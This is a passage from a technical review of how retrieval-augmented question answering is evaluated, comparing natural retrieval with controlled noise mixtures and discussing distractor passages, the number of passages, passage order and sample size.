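Grading errors, by contrast, lower the scores. If Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o make grading mistakes equally often and independently, an agreement of 93 percent would mean that each is wrong about 3.6 percent of the time. If those mistakes were random, a perfectly consistent reader would lose about 3.5 points on the no-degradation rate and almost 10 on order robustness. The real effect is probably smaller, since a grader will usually mark two identically worded answers the same way. But a difference of a few points between two models on order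 robustness may be due to the grader as much as to the models.

Cao and colleagues respond to the objection about useless models by saying that their metrics complement accuracy and do not replace it. That seems right, and it suggests reporting at least three numbers: accuracy from memory, accuracy with passages, and the share of answers that were correct from memory but wrong with passages. The second number is enough for a user who cares only about how many answers are correct, but someone replacing an existing system may care more about the third, because people notice when a system fails on questions it used to answer correctly.

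### Readers that peak early

More passages help on average, but readers differ. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) also used real retrieval and tracked each reader's score as K increased. Some readers improved steadily, while others peaked early and then declined because distracting passages misled them. The paper proposes two further scores, one for how stable a reader's performance is as K changes and one for how well it scales with more passages.

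They conclude that a reader's ability to handle noise matters more than better retrieval. Changing the retriever, reranker or prompt moved the scores but did not fundamentally change which readers gained from a larger K and which declined. This is awkward for the view that only a natural test can measure robustness. The experiment used natural top-K inputs and found that the response to K depends mostly on the reader, as supporters of controlled mixtures would expect.

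The retriever still affects how many questions the reader gets right. On Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with ColBERT, a neural retriever, raised the share of gold paragraphs found in the top five from 8.0 to 25.7 percent, and the readers' F1 rose by 9 points on average. On HotpotQA the share rose from 34.6 to 49.9 percent, but F1 rose by only 4 points, presumably because the readers still had to combine two paragraphs. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the share rose only from 19.6 to 20.7 percent, but F1 still rose by 4 points.

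The gold labels alone don't seem to explain the BioASQ result. ColBERT may have returned more relevant passages that nobody had marked as gold, or its irrelevant passages may have done less harm. Testing on natural top-K results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An experimenter can recover some of that detail by sorting the results afterwards. Hsia and colleagues separated out the questions for which the search had returned no gold passage. On these questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, almost all the readers did worse with the retrieved passages than with none. The exception was the FLAN family, older models from Google, which did better with the passages at every K.

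Part of the explanation may lie in passages that come close to the answer. In some cases the search missed the gold paragraph but returned another paragraph from the same Wikipedia page. With five passages from Natural Questions searches of this kind, the readers' accuracy was:

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLAN models | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% |
| Llama 2 models | 8% |
| Llama 3 models | 4% |
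| Claude Haiku | 3% |

These passages may have offered keywords and clues that the FLAN models used better than the others. On the biomedical questions, GPT-3.5 (given five or more passages) and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also did better with passages that included no gold one than with no passages. Hsia and colleagues suggest that readers may resist misleading passages better in a specialist field and fall back on what they learned in training. But falling back on training would only explain matching the no-passage score, and these readers exceeded it. A simpler explanation would be that some of the passages were relevant but not marked as gold.

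Another drawback of sorting is that the groups change as K grows. The search finds a gold passage for more questions, and those still without one are probably harder. A falling curve for the questions without gold passages may then reflect harder questions as well as more noise. A controlled mixture uses the same questions at every noise level.

### How many passages to use

Advice on K is correspondingly mixed. Cao and colleagues' results favor adding more passages, even up to 100. *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* puts the best number for question answering at 5 to 10. On two specialist scientific collections, *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as K increased, peaking at K = 3 for materials science and K = 5 for adjuvants (substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect). The paper promotes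 a rival method that does not put passages in the prompt, which could bias it against retrieval. However, its main comparison used the best K for each collection, which is fair to retrieval.

These findings can be reconciled. A popular fact appears in many places on Wikipedia, so a longer list of results keeps adding passages that contain the answer. A small private collection may mention a fact only once, so every passage retrieved after that one is noise. The paper on specialist collections attributes the decline to added distractors and describes the problem as particularly serious in private scientific collections that are split into chunks.

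A reader can have high size robustness and still do best with a small K. Suppose that going from 10 passages to 100 corrects a reader's answers to 5 percent of all questions but makes it miss another 6 percent that it had right. Accuracy falls by a point, so K = 10 is better and also takes much less computation. The reader's size robustness on this comparison is still 94 percent, because the metric counts only the losses. Someone choosing K also needs the accuracy at each value.

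Tests on newer reader models don't settle whether three passages or five work better. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) compared the two using seven models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families on tests in biology, law and finance. Five passages did better in 11 of the 21 comparisons and three did better in 10, and the difference was below one point in 17 of them.

These exceptions make a single recommendation risky. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worse with five passages than with three on all three tests, and its finance score fell from 24.86 to 21.37. Qwen3-8B did better with five on all three. On the finance test, OLMo-2-7B lost 5 points with five passages, while its successor OLMo-3-7B gained 0.4. An experiment on only one of these models could have favored either three or five passages, depending on the model.

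### When the reader does the searching

Many current systems are search agents, which write their own queries, read the list of results and decide which pages to open. For an agent, K is the number of results per search. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents built on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a wrong hint about the answer, and raised the number of results from five to 20 for 100 questions. The share of gold pages among the results rose by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 14.0). Accuracy rose by 0.5 points (−5.0 to 6.0), so the experiment cannot rule out a modest gain or loss.

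The agents did not seem to read the extra evidence. The share of runs in which an agent opened a gold page changed by −1.0 point (−7.0 to 5.0). Agents also left gold pages unopened in runs without a wrong hint. With no hint, the Qwen3.5 agent's searches returned 50.4 percent of the gold pages on average, but it opened a gold page in only 31 percent of runs and answered correctly in 29 percent.

With 20 results instead of five, Qwen3.5 adopted the wrong hint 7 points more often (interval 0 to 15), while Nemotron adopted it 12 points less often (−21 to −3). An agent that sees a longer list may then write different queries or stop searching sooner, so the passages it retrieves later depend partly on its own behavior. The experiment therefore compares the two settings as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of the 15 additional results on the agent's answers.

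## What a real retriever returns that fixed mixtures leave out

The noise in a hand-built input can come from a real search, as in RGB and HotpotQA's distractor setting. The experimenter still decides which passages to include, how many, and how to arrange them. To tell whether those decisions change scores, researchers need to know how much harm a particular passage does, which the noise ratio does not measure.

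### Scoring a single passage

Amiraz and colleagues devised a score for this, called the distracting effect. They give the reader a question and one irrelevant passage, with instructions to answer from the passage alone, to ignore its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. For question *q* and passage *p*, the score is

*DE(q, p)* = 1 − *P*(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*),

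where *P* is the probability that the reader declines. The reader doesn't have to write anything. The researchers put "NO-RESPONSE" into the prompt as the answer, run the model over the text once, and look up the probability that it gave to the first token of that reply.

One test question asks when the anime series One Piece first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). The search returned a passage about another company's dubbed episodes, which reached the network on September 29, 2007. This passage scored 1.0 with all seven readers in the study. A passage by the language model Claude, about Asian broadcasters negotiating for the series, scored below 0.15 with all seven. When Llama-3.2-3B received the correct passage along with the retrieved one, it answered "September 29, 2007". When it received the correct passage along with Claude's, it answered "April 2005".

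The score makes sense only for irrelevant passages, since a reader should answer from a relevant one. The filter described earlier removes passages that contain or imply the reference answer, but the dataset may not list every right answer to a question. A passage with an unlisted right answer would stay in the noise and get a high score because it is useful.

A passage can also score high without misleading the reader, if the reader ignores the instructions and answers from memory. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that memory would raise all of those scores about equally. But they also sort passages into hard distractors (scores above 0.8) and weak ones (below 0.2), and those cutoffs apply across questions. The problem is worst for Falcon-3-3B, which often answers no matter what the passage contains and whose scores cluster near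 1.

### Whether readers agree on what is hard

A mixture built from one reader's scores is a fair test of other readers only if they find the same passages hard. Amiraz and colleagues compared seven readers from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two readers put the passages in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 across the pairs. In *Beyond Relevance*, a short version of the paper, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that distraction is "an intrinsic property of passages".

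That seems too strong for a correlation of 0.47, although the five lowest figures all involve Falcon-3-3B. Without it, the range is 0.58 to 0.76. Scores for a single passage can still differ widely between readers. For a question about which movie has the song "On the Road Again", Claude wrote a passage that mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* and calls the connection a popular misconception. The passage scored 1.0 with Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.44 with Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even though it also had a passage naming the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. So an experimenter can use one reader's scores to build a test that is hard for others on average, but any single passage may not be hard for all of them.

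### Hard and weak distractors next to a gold passage

To check that the score predicts damage, Amiraz and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions and gave each reader the gold passage, either alone or with one distractor. They ran both orders and averaged the results. The table gives each reader's accuracy with the gold passage alone, in percent, and the points it lost when a distractor was there too:

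| Reader | Gold alone | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The three smallest readers lost the most to weak distractors. Every reader lost 5 to 8 points more with a hard distractor than with a weak one, even though both kinds of input have one relevant passage and a noise ratio of 0.5.

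About 72 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's scores fall in either the weak or the hard range, as do around 90 percent of the Qwen readers' scores, so the continuous score mostly sorts passages into two groups. These groups don't match the old split between random and on-topic passages, because many on-topic passages are weak distractors.

### Where the hard ones appear

Amiraz and colleagues also ran a dense retriever over Wikipedia and averaged the distracting effect of the irrelevant passages at each of the top 20 ranks. The average fell at lower ranks for every retrieval method and reader they tried. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting. They argue that an irrelevant passage reaches the top by resembling an answer, and that one that gets past both a retriever and a reranker resembles an answer even more closely.

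Part of the pattern may have other causes. The average at rank 1 covers only questions whose top passage was irrelevant. A good retriever ranks a relevant passage first for many questions, so the remaining ones are probably harder or more ambiguous than usual. Relevant passages that the filter missed would also tend to rank near the top, where they would look like hard distractors.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) took more care over the labels. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge each passage's relevance, with a prompt designed to avoid marking useful passages as irrelevant. They still found that hard distractors appear mostly at high ranks and that passages further down score close to 0.

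They compared BM25 and a dense retriever, BGE, each with and without a reranker, on a copy of Wikipedia split into 27.5 million passages. The reranker reordered the first 25 results. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one hard distractor in the top K, averaged over three datasets with 500 questions from each.

| Search system | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 66.5 |
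| BM25 and reranker | 49.3 | 59.6 | 66.5 |
| BGE | 49.8 | 62.8 | 76.1 |
| BGE and reranker | 52.7 | 65.5 | 76.1 |

At K = 25 the reranker doesn't change the share of hard distractors, because it only reorders the same 25 passages. At K = 5 it raises BM25's share from 37 to 49 percent. The hard distractors were further down BM25's list, and the reranker moved them up along with the relevant passages.

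BGE beats BM25 on both hit rate and precision, but it also returns more hard distractors, which is why Cuconasu and colleagues call retrieval a "double-edged sword." The benefit is much larger than the harm, though. Given the top five passages in the retriever's order, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 51.2 percent of questions correctly with BM25 and 68.5 percent with BGE and the reranker.

The offsetting loss may be small. The better system put a hard distractor in the top five for an extra 15.6 percent of questions (52.7 − 37.1). In the table of gold passages and distractors above, one hard distractor lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.7 points. If the effect were the same here, the extra distractors would lower accuracy by 0.156 × 8.7 ≈ 1.4 points. The true loss could be higher, since a hard distractor may do more harm when no relevant passage comes with it, and some lists contain several, but it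 would have to be many times higher to cancel the gain.

The paper's conclusion also slightly overstates the finding when it claims that retrievers return passages that lower accuracy in more than 60 percent of the test questions. The researchers measured how often hard distractors were present, not how often they turned a right answer into a wrong one. Judging by the figures above, they probably did so in closer to one question in twenty.

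### Noise that search does not find

If search reliably returned the most misleading passages available, nobody would need to write any. Amiraz and colleagues tested this by collecting one irrelevant passage per question from each of eight methods. Two were the dense retriever with and without a reranker. Two more used a modified retriever that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's, so that it looks for passages close to the question but far from the answer. For the other four, Claude wrote a passage of a set type:

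- a true passage on a related topic;
- a hypothetical or past situation in which the answer would be different;
- a wrong answer that the passage denies;
- a wrong answer that the passage presents as uncertain.

As measured with Llama-3.1-8B, the reranked retriever supplied the most distracting of the eight passages for 52 percent of questions, and another method supplied it for the rest.

That 48 percent includes questions where the winner came from another retrieval method. A single written passage scored higher than all seven alternatives for 28 percent of questions, and a single passage from one of the other three retrieval methods did so for 9 percent. The rest of the 48 percent were ties, which Amiraz and colleagues define as a difference of less than 0.01.

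An advantage of controlled mixtures is that they can include misleading passages that natural retrieval misses. For at least 28 percent of questions, a reader model tested only on natural results from this Wikipedia search would never receive the most misleading passage that the researchers could produce. It might receive something similar after deployment on a different collection, such as a web forum where people repeat and correct rumors. The problem is worse with small collections, which may hold only one document on a topic and so offer no natural distractors about it.

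But written noise is not always harder. The related-topic passages, the closest to ordinary on-topic noise, were the most distracting for only 12 percent of questions, the lowest share of the eight methods. The denied and uncertain answers were the most effective distractors among the written types, but they are probably rare in an encyclopedia, so a mixture made of them would test a real weakness at an unrealistic frequency. Amiraz and colleagues also trained readers on the hardest passages.

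### Strong and weak retrievers

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a natural test and a controlled test of the same question. In the natural test, four language models answered Natural Questions from growing numbers of retrieved passages. The dense retriever e5 found a relevant passage in its top 40 for 90 percent of questions, compared with 73 percent for BM25. As passages were added, accuracy with e5 rose at first and then dropped sharply or leveled off, while accuracy with BM25 mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

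The e5 and BM25 curves also reflect how many relevant passages each retriever returns and how early they appear, so they don't by themselves show that e5's noise is worse. Once e5 has retrieved the answer, each further passage can only add repetition or noise, while a further BM25 passage may supply the answer for the first time.

The controlled test removes that difference. For each question, Jin and colleagues started with one gold passage, then went down a retriever's ranking, skipping every passage that contained the answer and adding the rest until the input reached the target length. They then shuffled the passages. The noise came from one of three retrievers (e5, BM25 or Contriever) or from random sampling, and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy generally fell as they added noise, and fell more when the noise came from stronger retrievers. Gemini-1.5-Pro held up well against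 random passages but not against retrieved ones.

This is good evidence that a retriever's mistakes become harder for readers to handle as the retriever improves, and showing it required a controlled mixture. But the mixture is artificial in that every question has exactly one relevant passage, however long the input. A longer natural list from e5 would often contain several. The better retriever still gave better results overall. Gemma-2-9B, one of the readers, was more accurate with e5 than with BM25 at every length that Jin and colleagues plotted for it, up to 40 passages.

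They illustrate the difference with a question about when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, for which the reference answer is "Till September". They labelled all five of e5's top irrelevant passages as concerning something in the question, compared with two of BM25's five and none of the random passages.

One of BM25's supposedly unrelated passages nearly answers the question. It describes the Oron people of southeastern Nigeria, gives September as the end of their wet season, and mentions south-west winds that bring heavy rain. It passed the filter because it does not contain the exact words "Till September". A few passages like this one in BM25's noise would make BM25's mistakes look milder than they are.

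### How much of a short list is noise

These studies use questions that a single passage can answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, counted what an e5 retriever returns for questions that need several. They sorted the top three passages into "golden" ones that directly support the answer, "inconsequential" ones that are related but not essential, and "irrelevant" ones that have nothing to do with the question. They did this for the full questions and again after splitting each question into simpler sub-questions. The figures are percentages of the retrieved passages:

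| Dataset | Golden | Inconsequential | Irrelevant | Golden, for sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 21.9 | 30.0 | 48.1 | 25.1 |
| MuSiQue | 12.9 | 35.7 | 51.4 | 16.7 |
| HotpotQA | 17.1 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 13.3 |

The noise ratio is between 78 and 87 percent in natural lists of only three passages. On MuSiQue, where questions need at least two pieces of evidence, the three passages include an average of 0.39 golden ones. The same paper also tests controlled mixtures of five passages, with noise ratios from 0 to 100 percent. Much of that range is less noisy than the average natural list, so a method could do well over most of the curve without helping on typical questions of this kind.

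Wang and colleagues report that searching with full questions returns more noise than searching with sub-questions. This was true on two of the datasets, but sub-questions did worse on HotpotQA, so splitting a question does not reliably make retrieval easier.

It is also surprising that about half of a dense retriever's top three passages are unrelated to the question, since all five e5 passages in the Nigeria example were related. The retriever may return more unrelated passages for multi-hop questions, or the two groups may define "related" differently. The three categories also don't include one for misleading passages, so the count doesn't indicate how many of the inconsequential passages are hard distractors.

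### A study that found no pattern

An earlier study, *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. It tested the claim by Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) that irrelevant passages similar to the question do more harm than dissimilar ones. The study used two 7-billion-parameter readers, Llama-2 and Mistral, and worked mainly with ASQA, a set of 948 ambiguous questions with long answers. Each input held five gold passages followed by five others.

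They first ranked the whole collection by similarity to the question, split the ranking into ten equal parts and drew noise from each. Noise from every part lowered the score, with no consistent trend from the most similar part to the least. But the collection has 21 million passages, so even the most similar tenth contains 2.1 million. Five random draws from it would include one of the 100 closest passages for only about one question in 4,000, so the test compared different kinds of nearly random passage.

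Leto and colleagues recognized that the tenths might be too coarse and ran a closer comparison with Mistral. The score is the percentage of the reference short answers that appear in the reader's answer:

| Input | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five gold passages | 50.7 | 48.7 to 52.8 |
| With the 5th to 10th nearest passages | 49.9 | 47.8 to 51.9 |
| With the 95th to 100th nearest passages | 49.2 | 47.1 to 51.5 |

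Closer passages did no more harm than distant ones, and perhaps slightly less. The intervals overlap too much for the experiment to have detected a difference of a point or two in either direction.

Several features of the design would hide the effect that Amiraz and colleagues found. The design leaves out the very top ranks, where hard distractors are most common. Five gold passages presumably make a reader harder to mislead than one does. A long answer gets full credit if it includes the right fact, even alongside a wrong one. Any passage outside the five marked ones counted as noise, so some of the closer passages may have contained useful evidence.

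The weak distractors also lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by about one point. The simplest way to reconcile the studies is that a passage's similarity to the question is a poor measure of how misleading it is, especially below the first few ranks. Experimenters who want hard noise in a mixture should measure how misleading the passages are rather than assume that any passage from the top 100 will do.

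### What a mixture takes apart

In a natural list, the number of relevant passages, the hardness of the noise, the rank of each passage and the difficulty of the question all come from the same search and vary together. Jin and colleagues isolated the effect of the retriever's mistakes by setting these factors separately, but this can produce combinations that seldom occur in real retrieval.

A real retriever returns more relevant passages for some questions than for others, which can change the average score even when the average noise ratio matches that of a fixed mixture. On the single-hop questions of Magic Mushroom, the benchmark with ten adjustable places, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 with no noise, 73.9 with 50 percent noise and 18.0 with only noise. If a search returned only relevant passages for half the questions and only noise for the other half, the average noise ratio would still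 be 50 percent, but the expected score would be (84.1 + 18.0) / 2 ≈ 51, about 23 points lower than with 50 percent noise for every question. Real searches are less extreme than this.

A real search tends to rank its relevant passages and its worst distractors close together at the top, though relevant passages can also appear far down the list. On ASQA, Leto and colleagues found that the median gold passage ranked eighth with a dense retriever, and a quarter ranked 25th or lower. Drawing noise at random or shuffling it removes the link between how distracting a passage is and where it ranks. However, Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2025 that reordering natural lists made little difference to accuracy.

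Question difficulty is the easiest of the four to overlook, because experimenters remove it when they choose the questions. Fang and colleagues required at least two relevant passages per question for RAG-Bench, so the test left out questions for which the search returned little besides misleading passages.

The 2025 measurements by Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that difficulty and noise are linked in natural lists. The table compares how often Qwen-2.5-7B answered correctly from memory with how often the reranked BGE search put a hard distractor in its top ten, both in percent:

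| Dataset | Correct from memory | Hard distractor in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 68.8 | 44.6 |
| Natural Questions | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| PopQA | 20.4 | 76.0 |

TriviaQA, the dataset the reader knew best, also had the least misleading search results. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a widely known fact probably appears in many passages, leaving less room for wrong ones near the top. A mixture that gave every question one hard distractor would make TriviaQA noisier than it is in practice, and would add that noise to the questions the reader was most likely to get right without any passages.

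## Does the position of a passage matter in practice?

Passage order is the clearest case of the two designs giving different results, because one research group ran both. Moving the single relevant passage in a hand-built input changes how often a reader answers correctly, but reordering the top five passages from a real retriever barely changes average accuracy.

### One passage moved among distractors

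Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, made the position effect famous. They took 2,655 Natural Questions and gave the reader one passage with the answer among 9, 19 or 29 distractors. The distractors were the passages that the retriever Contriever ranked highest among those without the answer. They stayed in order of rank while the answer passage moved. These are the accuracies with 20 passages, in percent:

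| Reader | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest when the answer passage was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. With the answer passage in tenth place, it did worse than with no passages at all. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B showed the same pattern much more weakly, with scores varying by only 4 to 5 points, and LongChat-13B mostly did best with the answer passage first. For Claude and MPT, adding distractors lowered scores far more than changing the position of the answer passage did. MPT-30B scored 81.9 with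 the answer passage alone and at best 56.3 with 19 distractors.

Accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve when Liu and colleagues used random passages as the noise, although every reader scored higher. The curve also persisted when they shuffled the distractors and told the reader that the order was random, but accuracy fell slightly when the answer passage came first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end. In the main experiment, the highest-ranked distractor always came first when the answer passage was in the middle. Part of the drop in accuracy in the middle may therefore come from having a strong distractor in first place, though the change of prompt could also explain why the results changed after shuffling.

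Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 on Contriever's unedited results. Going beyond 20 passages raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, even though the longer lists contained the answer more often. They suggested reranking to move relevant passages toward the start. But this experiment varied the length of the list, not its order, so it could not show whether reordering retrieved passages helps.

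### Readers with different preferences

*Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau et al., 2025) tests the relevant passage at every position in lists of five and ten passages. With random noise, position had no significant effect on the three larger readers. With on-topic noise from BM25, position had a clear effect, but the effect differed between models. When the relevant passage moved from first to last of five on Natural Questions, the match score (which checks whether the reference answer appears in the output) fell by 12.45 percent for Llama-2-7B and 2.72 percent for Solar-10.7B, and rose by 6.81 percent for Mixtral-8x7B. The same move among random passages changed each score by less than 2 percent.

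On HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B did best with the relevant passage in the middle three places, the opposite of the U-shaped pattern. In the earlier study, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B favored the end of a 20-passage list, but Hutter and colleagues found that it favored the start of shorter lists. The two experiments differed in prompt, retriever and list length, so a position preference measured in one setup may not hold for the same model in another.

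Hutter and colleagues also inserted the relevant passage into unfiltered BM25 results, where other passages might contain the answer too. Average scores were slightly higher than with filtered noise, and the position effect was slightly weaker on HotpotQA.

### Both designs in one study

*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, which counted hard distractors in real search results, also tested passage order. Its conference version (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 questions for a controlled experiment and another 1,500 for a natural one, drawn equally from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

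In the controlled experiments, moving one relevant passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by up to 5 points. Moving one hard distractor among the weak ones instead gave the whole list a distracting effect of 0.36 to 0.44 when the hard distractor was near either end and 0.28 to 0.34 when it was in the middle. A misleading passage therefore has more effect in the same positions where a relevant passage is more useful.

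The third experiment combined the two kinds of passage. These are Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracies with five passages, in percent:

| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Adding a hard distractor lowered the score by 5 to 8 points wherever it was placed. Putting it fifth instead of third lowered the score by another 2.3 points when the relevant passage was first or second, but raised it by 0.8 points when the relevant passage was fourth. One test question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The reference answer is 2002, and the second passage lists that year's Salt Lake City games. Qwen answered 1996 when a passage about the Summer Games was fifth, and 2002 when that passage was third.

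In the natural part, the reader got the top five passages from the reranked BGE search, in one of five orders. Two of the orders used what the controlled part had revealed about each reader. One puts the highest-ranked passages where the reader makes best use of a relevant passage, which for Qwen means the top passage goes fifth and the next goes first. The other puts them where a distractor does least harm, so Qwen's top passage goes third. The accuracies are in percent:

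| Order of the top five | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's ranking | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Reversed, with the best next to the question | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Best passages where relevant ones help most | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Best passages where distractors harm least | 70.8 | 75.5 |

None of the other four orders differed significantly from random order, for these two readers or for two smaller Llama models. The same was true for Qwen with plain BGE, with BM25, with BM25 and a reranker, and with ColBERT. Cuconasu and colleagues repeated the tests with ten passages, leaving out ColBERT, and found one exception. With plain BGE, the order built around Qwen's preferred positions scored 71.0, compared with 68.9 for random order. That is one significant result in 60 comparisons with random order, and chance alone would produce about three at the 5 percent level.

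But most systems do not use random order, and one that passes on the retriever's ranking should compare it with other orders. Reversing that ranking, which puts the top-ranked passage next to the question, beat the original order in 13 of 15 comparisons across readers, search systems and list lengths, by 0.9 points on average. The comparisons share questions, so they are not independent, but a small advantage for the reversed order seems more likely than none.

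### Do the distractors cancel the effect?

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the small differences to how real retrievers rank passages. Relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so an order that puts the top-ranked passages in good positions puts both kinds there. The gain from the relevant passages roughly offsets the harm from the distractors.

Good evidence supports both premises. The rank measurements in the previous section show the hardest distractors near the top, and the controlled experiments show that readers respond more strongly to both kinds of passage near the start or end of the input. *Found in the Middle* (2024) offers a reason for this stronger response. It measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output, and found that models favor the first and last passages whatever they contain.

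The conclusion that the two effects cancel is harder to establish, because the results would look much the same if they did not. A strong search system often returns several relevant passages, so at least one is likely to be in a good position whatever the order. Some lists contain no relevant passage, and reordering them cannot add one. The reader can also answer some questions from memory. Llama-3.3-70B answered 92.2 percent of the TriviaQA questions without any passages, so passage order could make little difference there.

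The effect may also have been too small to detect. In the controlled test with no hard distractor, Qwen averaged 80.3 percent over the five positions and 82.7 percent at its best position. Always putting the relevant passage in the best position would therefore gain 2.4 points over random order, even if every list held exactly one relevant passage and the system could identify it. With 1,500 questions, a difference of about 2 points is near the limit of what the natural test could detect.

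One result also fits cancellation poorly. In the controlled test without a hard distractor, moving Qwen's best passage from first place to fifth gained 1.9 points. Cancellation should have made the gain smaller in the natural test, but with reranked BGE results, switching from the retriever's ranking to the order built around Qwen's preferences gained 3.2 points. This larger gain may be partly luck, since the same switch gained only 0.8 points with plain BGE and lost 0.2 with BM25.

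If hard distractors hide the position effect, it should reappear in lists that have none, and more strongly in those with exactly one relevant passage. This could be tested directly, since about 47 percent of the top-five lists from BGE and the reranker contained no hard distractor. A better test would replace each hard distractor with a weak one and rerun the five orders, which would keep the questions the same. So far, the data are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it.

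The controlled table also shows that reordering passages has limited value, even if the explanation is right. Qwen's best score with a hard distractor present was 76.7 percent, with the relevant passage fifth and the hard distractor third. Replacing the hard distractor with a weak one raised the score to 82.7 percent. A system that could identify the misleading passage would gain more by deleting it than by moving it.

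### Steady averages, changing answers

Average accuracy can stay about the same while many individual answers change. Qwen answered 1,028 of the 1,500 questions correctly with the retriever's ranking and 1,065 in random order, a gap of 37. Cuconasu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which depends only on the questions whose answers change between correct and incorrect when the order changes. If they ran it on all 1,500 questions together, that gap could be non-significant only if at least 357 answers, about 24 percent, had changed in this way.

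That is a lot of changed answers for a 2.5-point difference, but it isn't implausible, since a score of 80 percent on Cao and colleagues' order metric implies a similar rate.

This may explain why several papers from 2026 still treat order as a serious problem in retrieved lists. *Rank4Gen* (2026) took the top five passages for each question, tested the relevant ones in every possible order, and also mixed them with irrelevant ones in six set patterns. Scores varied substantially, and the pattern differed between readers. But the experiment also varied which passages were in the input, which can change the score regardless of order. In addition, the best of many orders for a question, picked after seeing the results, will beat a random order by luck alone, whereas a deployed system has to choose its order in advance.

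*ReFilter* (2026) reports that shuffling the retrieved passages hurt a standard RAG system more than it hurt the paper's own method. *Stable-RAG* (2026) compares the original and shuffled order of Contriever's results and proposes training that makes answers more consistent across orders. Both papers promote a remedy for order sensitivity, which creates some incentive to find it. Consistency is still valuable in itself to anyone whose users expect the same answer when they repeat a question.

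### How many questions an order test needs

When many answers change in both directions, the measured effect of order depends heavily on which questions are in the test. Suppose that switching between two orders changes the verdict on 20 percent of questions, with gains and losses equally likely, so that the true effect on accuracy is zero. The measured difference would still vary by chance:

| Questions in the test | Range that covers 95% of measured differences |
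|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.4 points |
| 500 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,500 | ±2.3 points |
| 2,655 | ±1.7 points |

A test with 50 questions could easily show a 10-point effect that does not exist, or miss a real one of that size. In *Lost in the Middle*, GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point spread across passage positions is far larger than chance would produce, but the 4-point spreads for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B are only about twice the range expected from chance in a single comparison.

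*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which set out to reproduce earlier findings on order and list length, reached the same conclusion by experiment. The study drew repeated subsets of questions at several sizes and found that the choice of questions was a major source of variance, and that small sets could hide or exaggerate order effects. It used the subsets to find how many questions give stable trends at a reasonable cost, then tested current models both with known relevant passages and with a real retriever. With the retriever, the effects of order and list length depended strongly on search quality and on the reader model, and conclusions from idealized inputs did not always hold.

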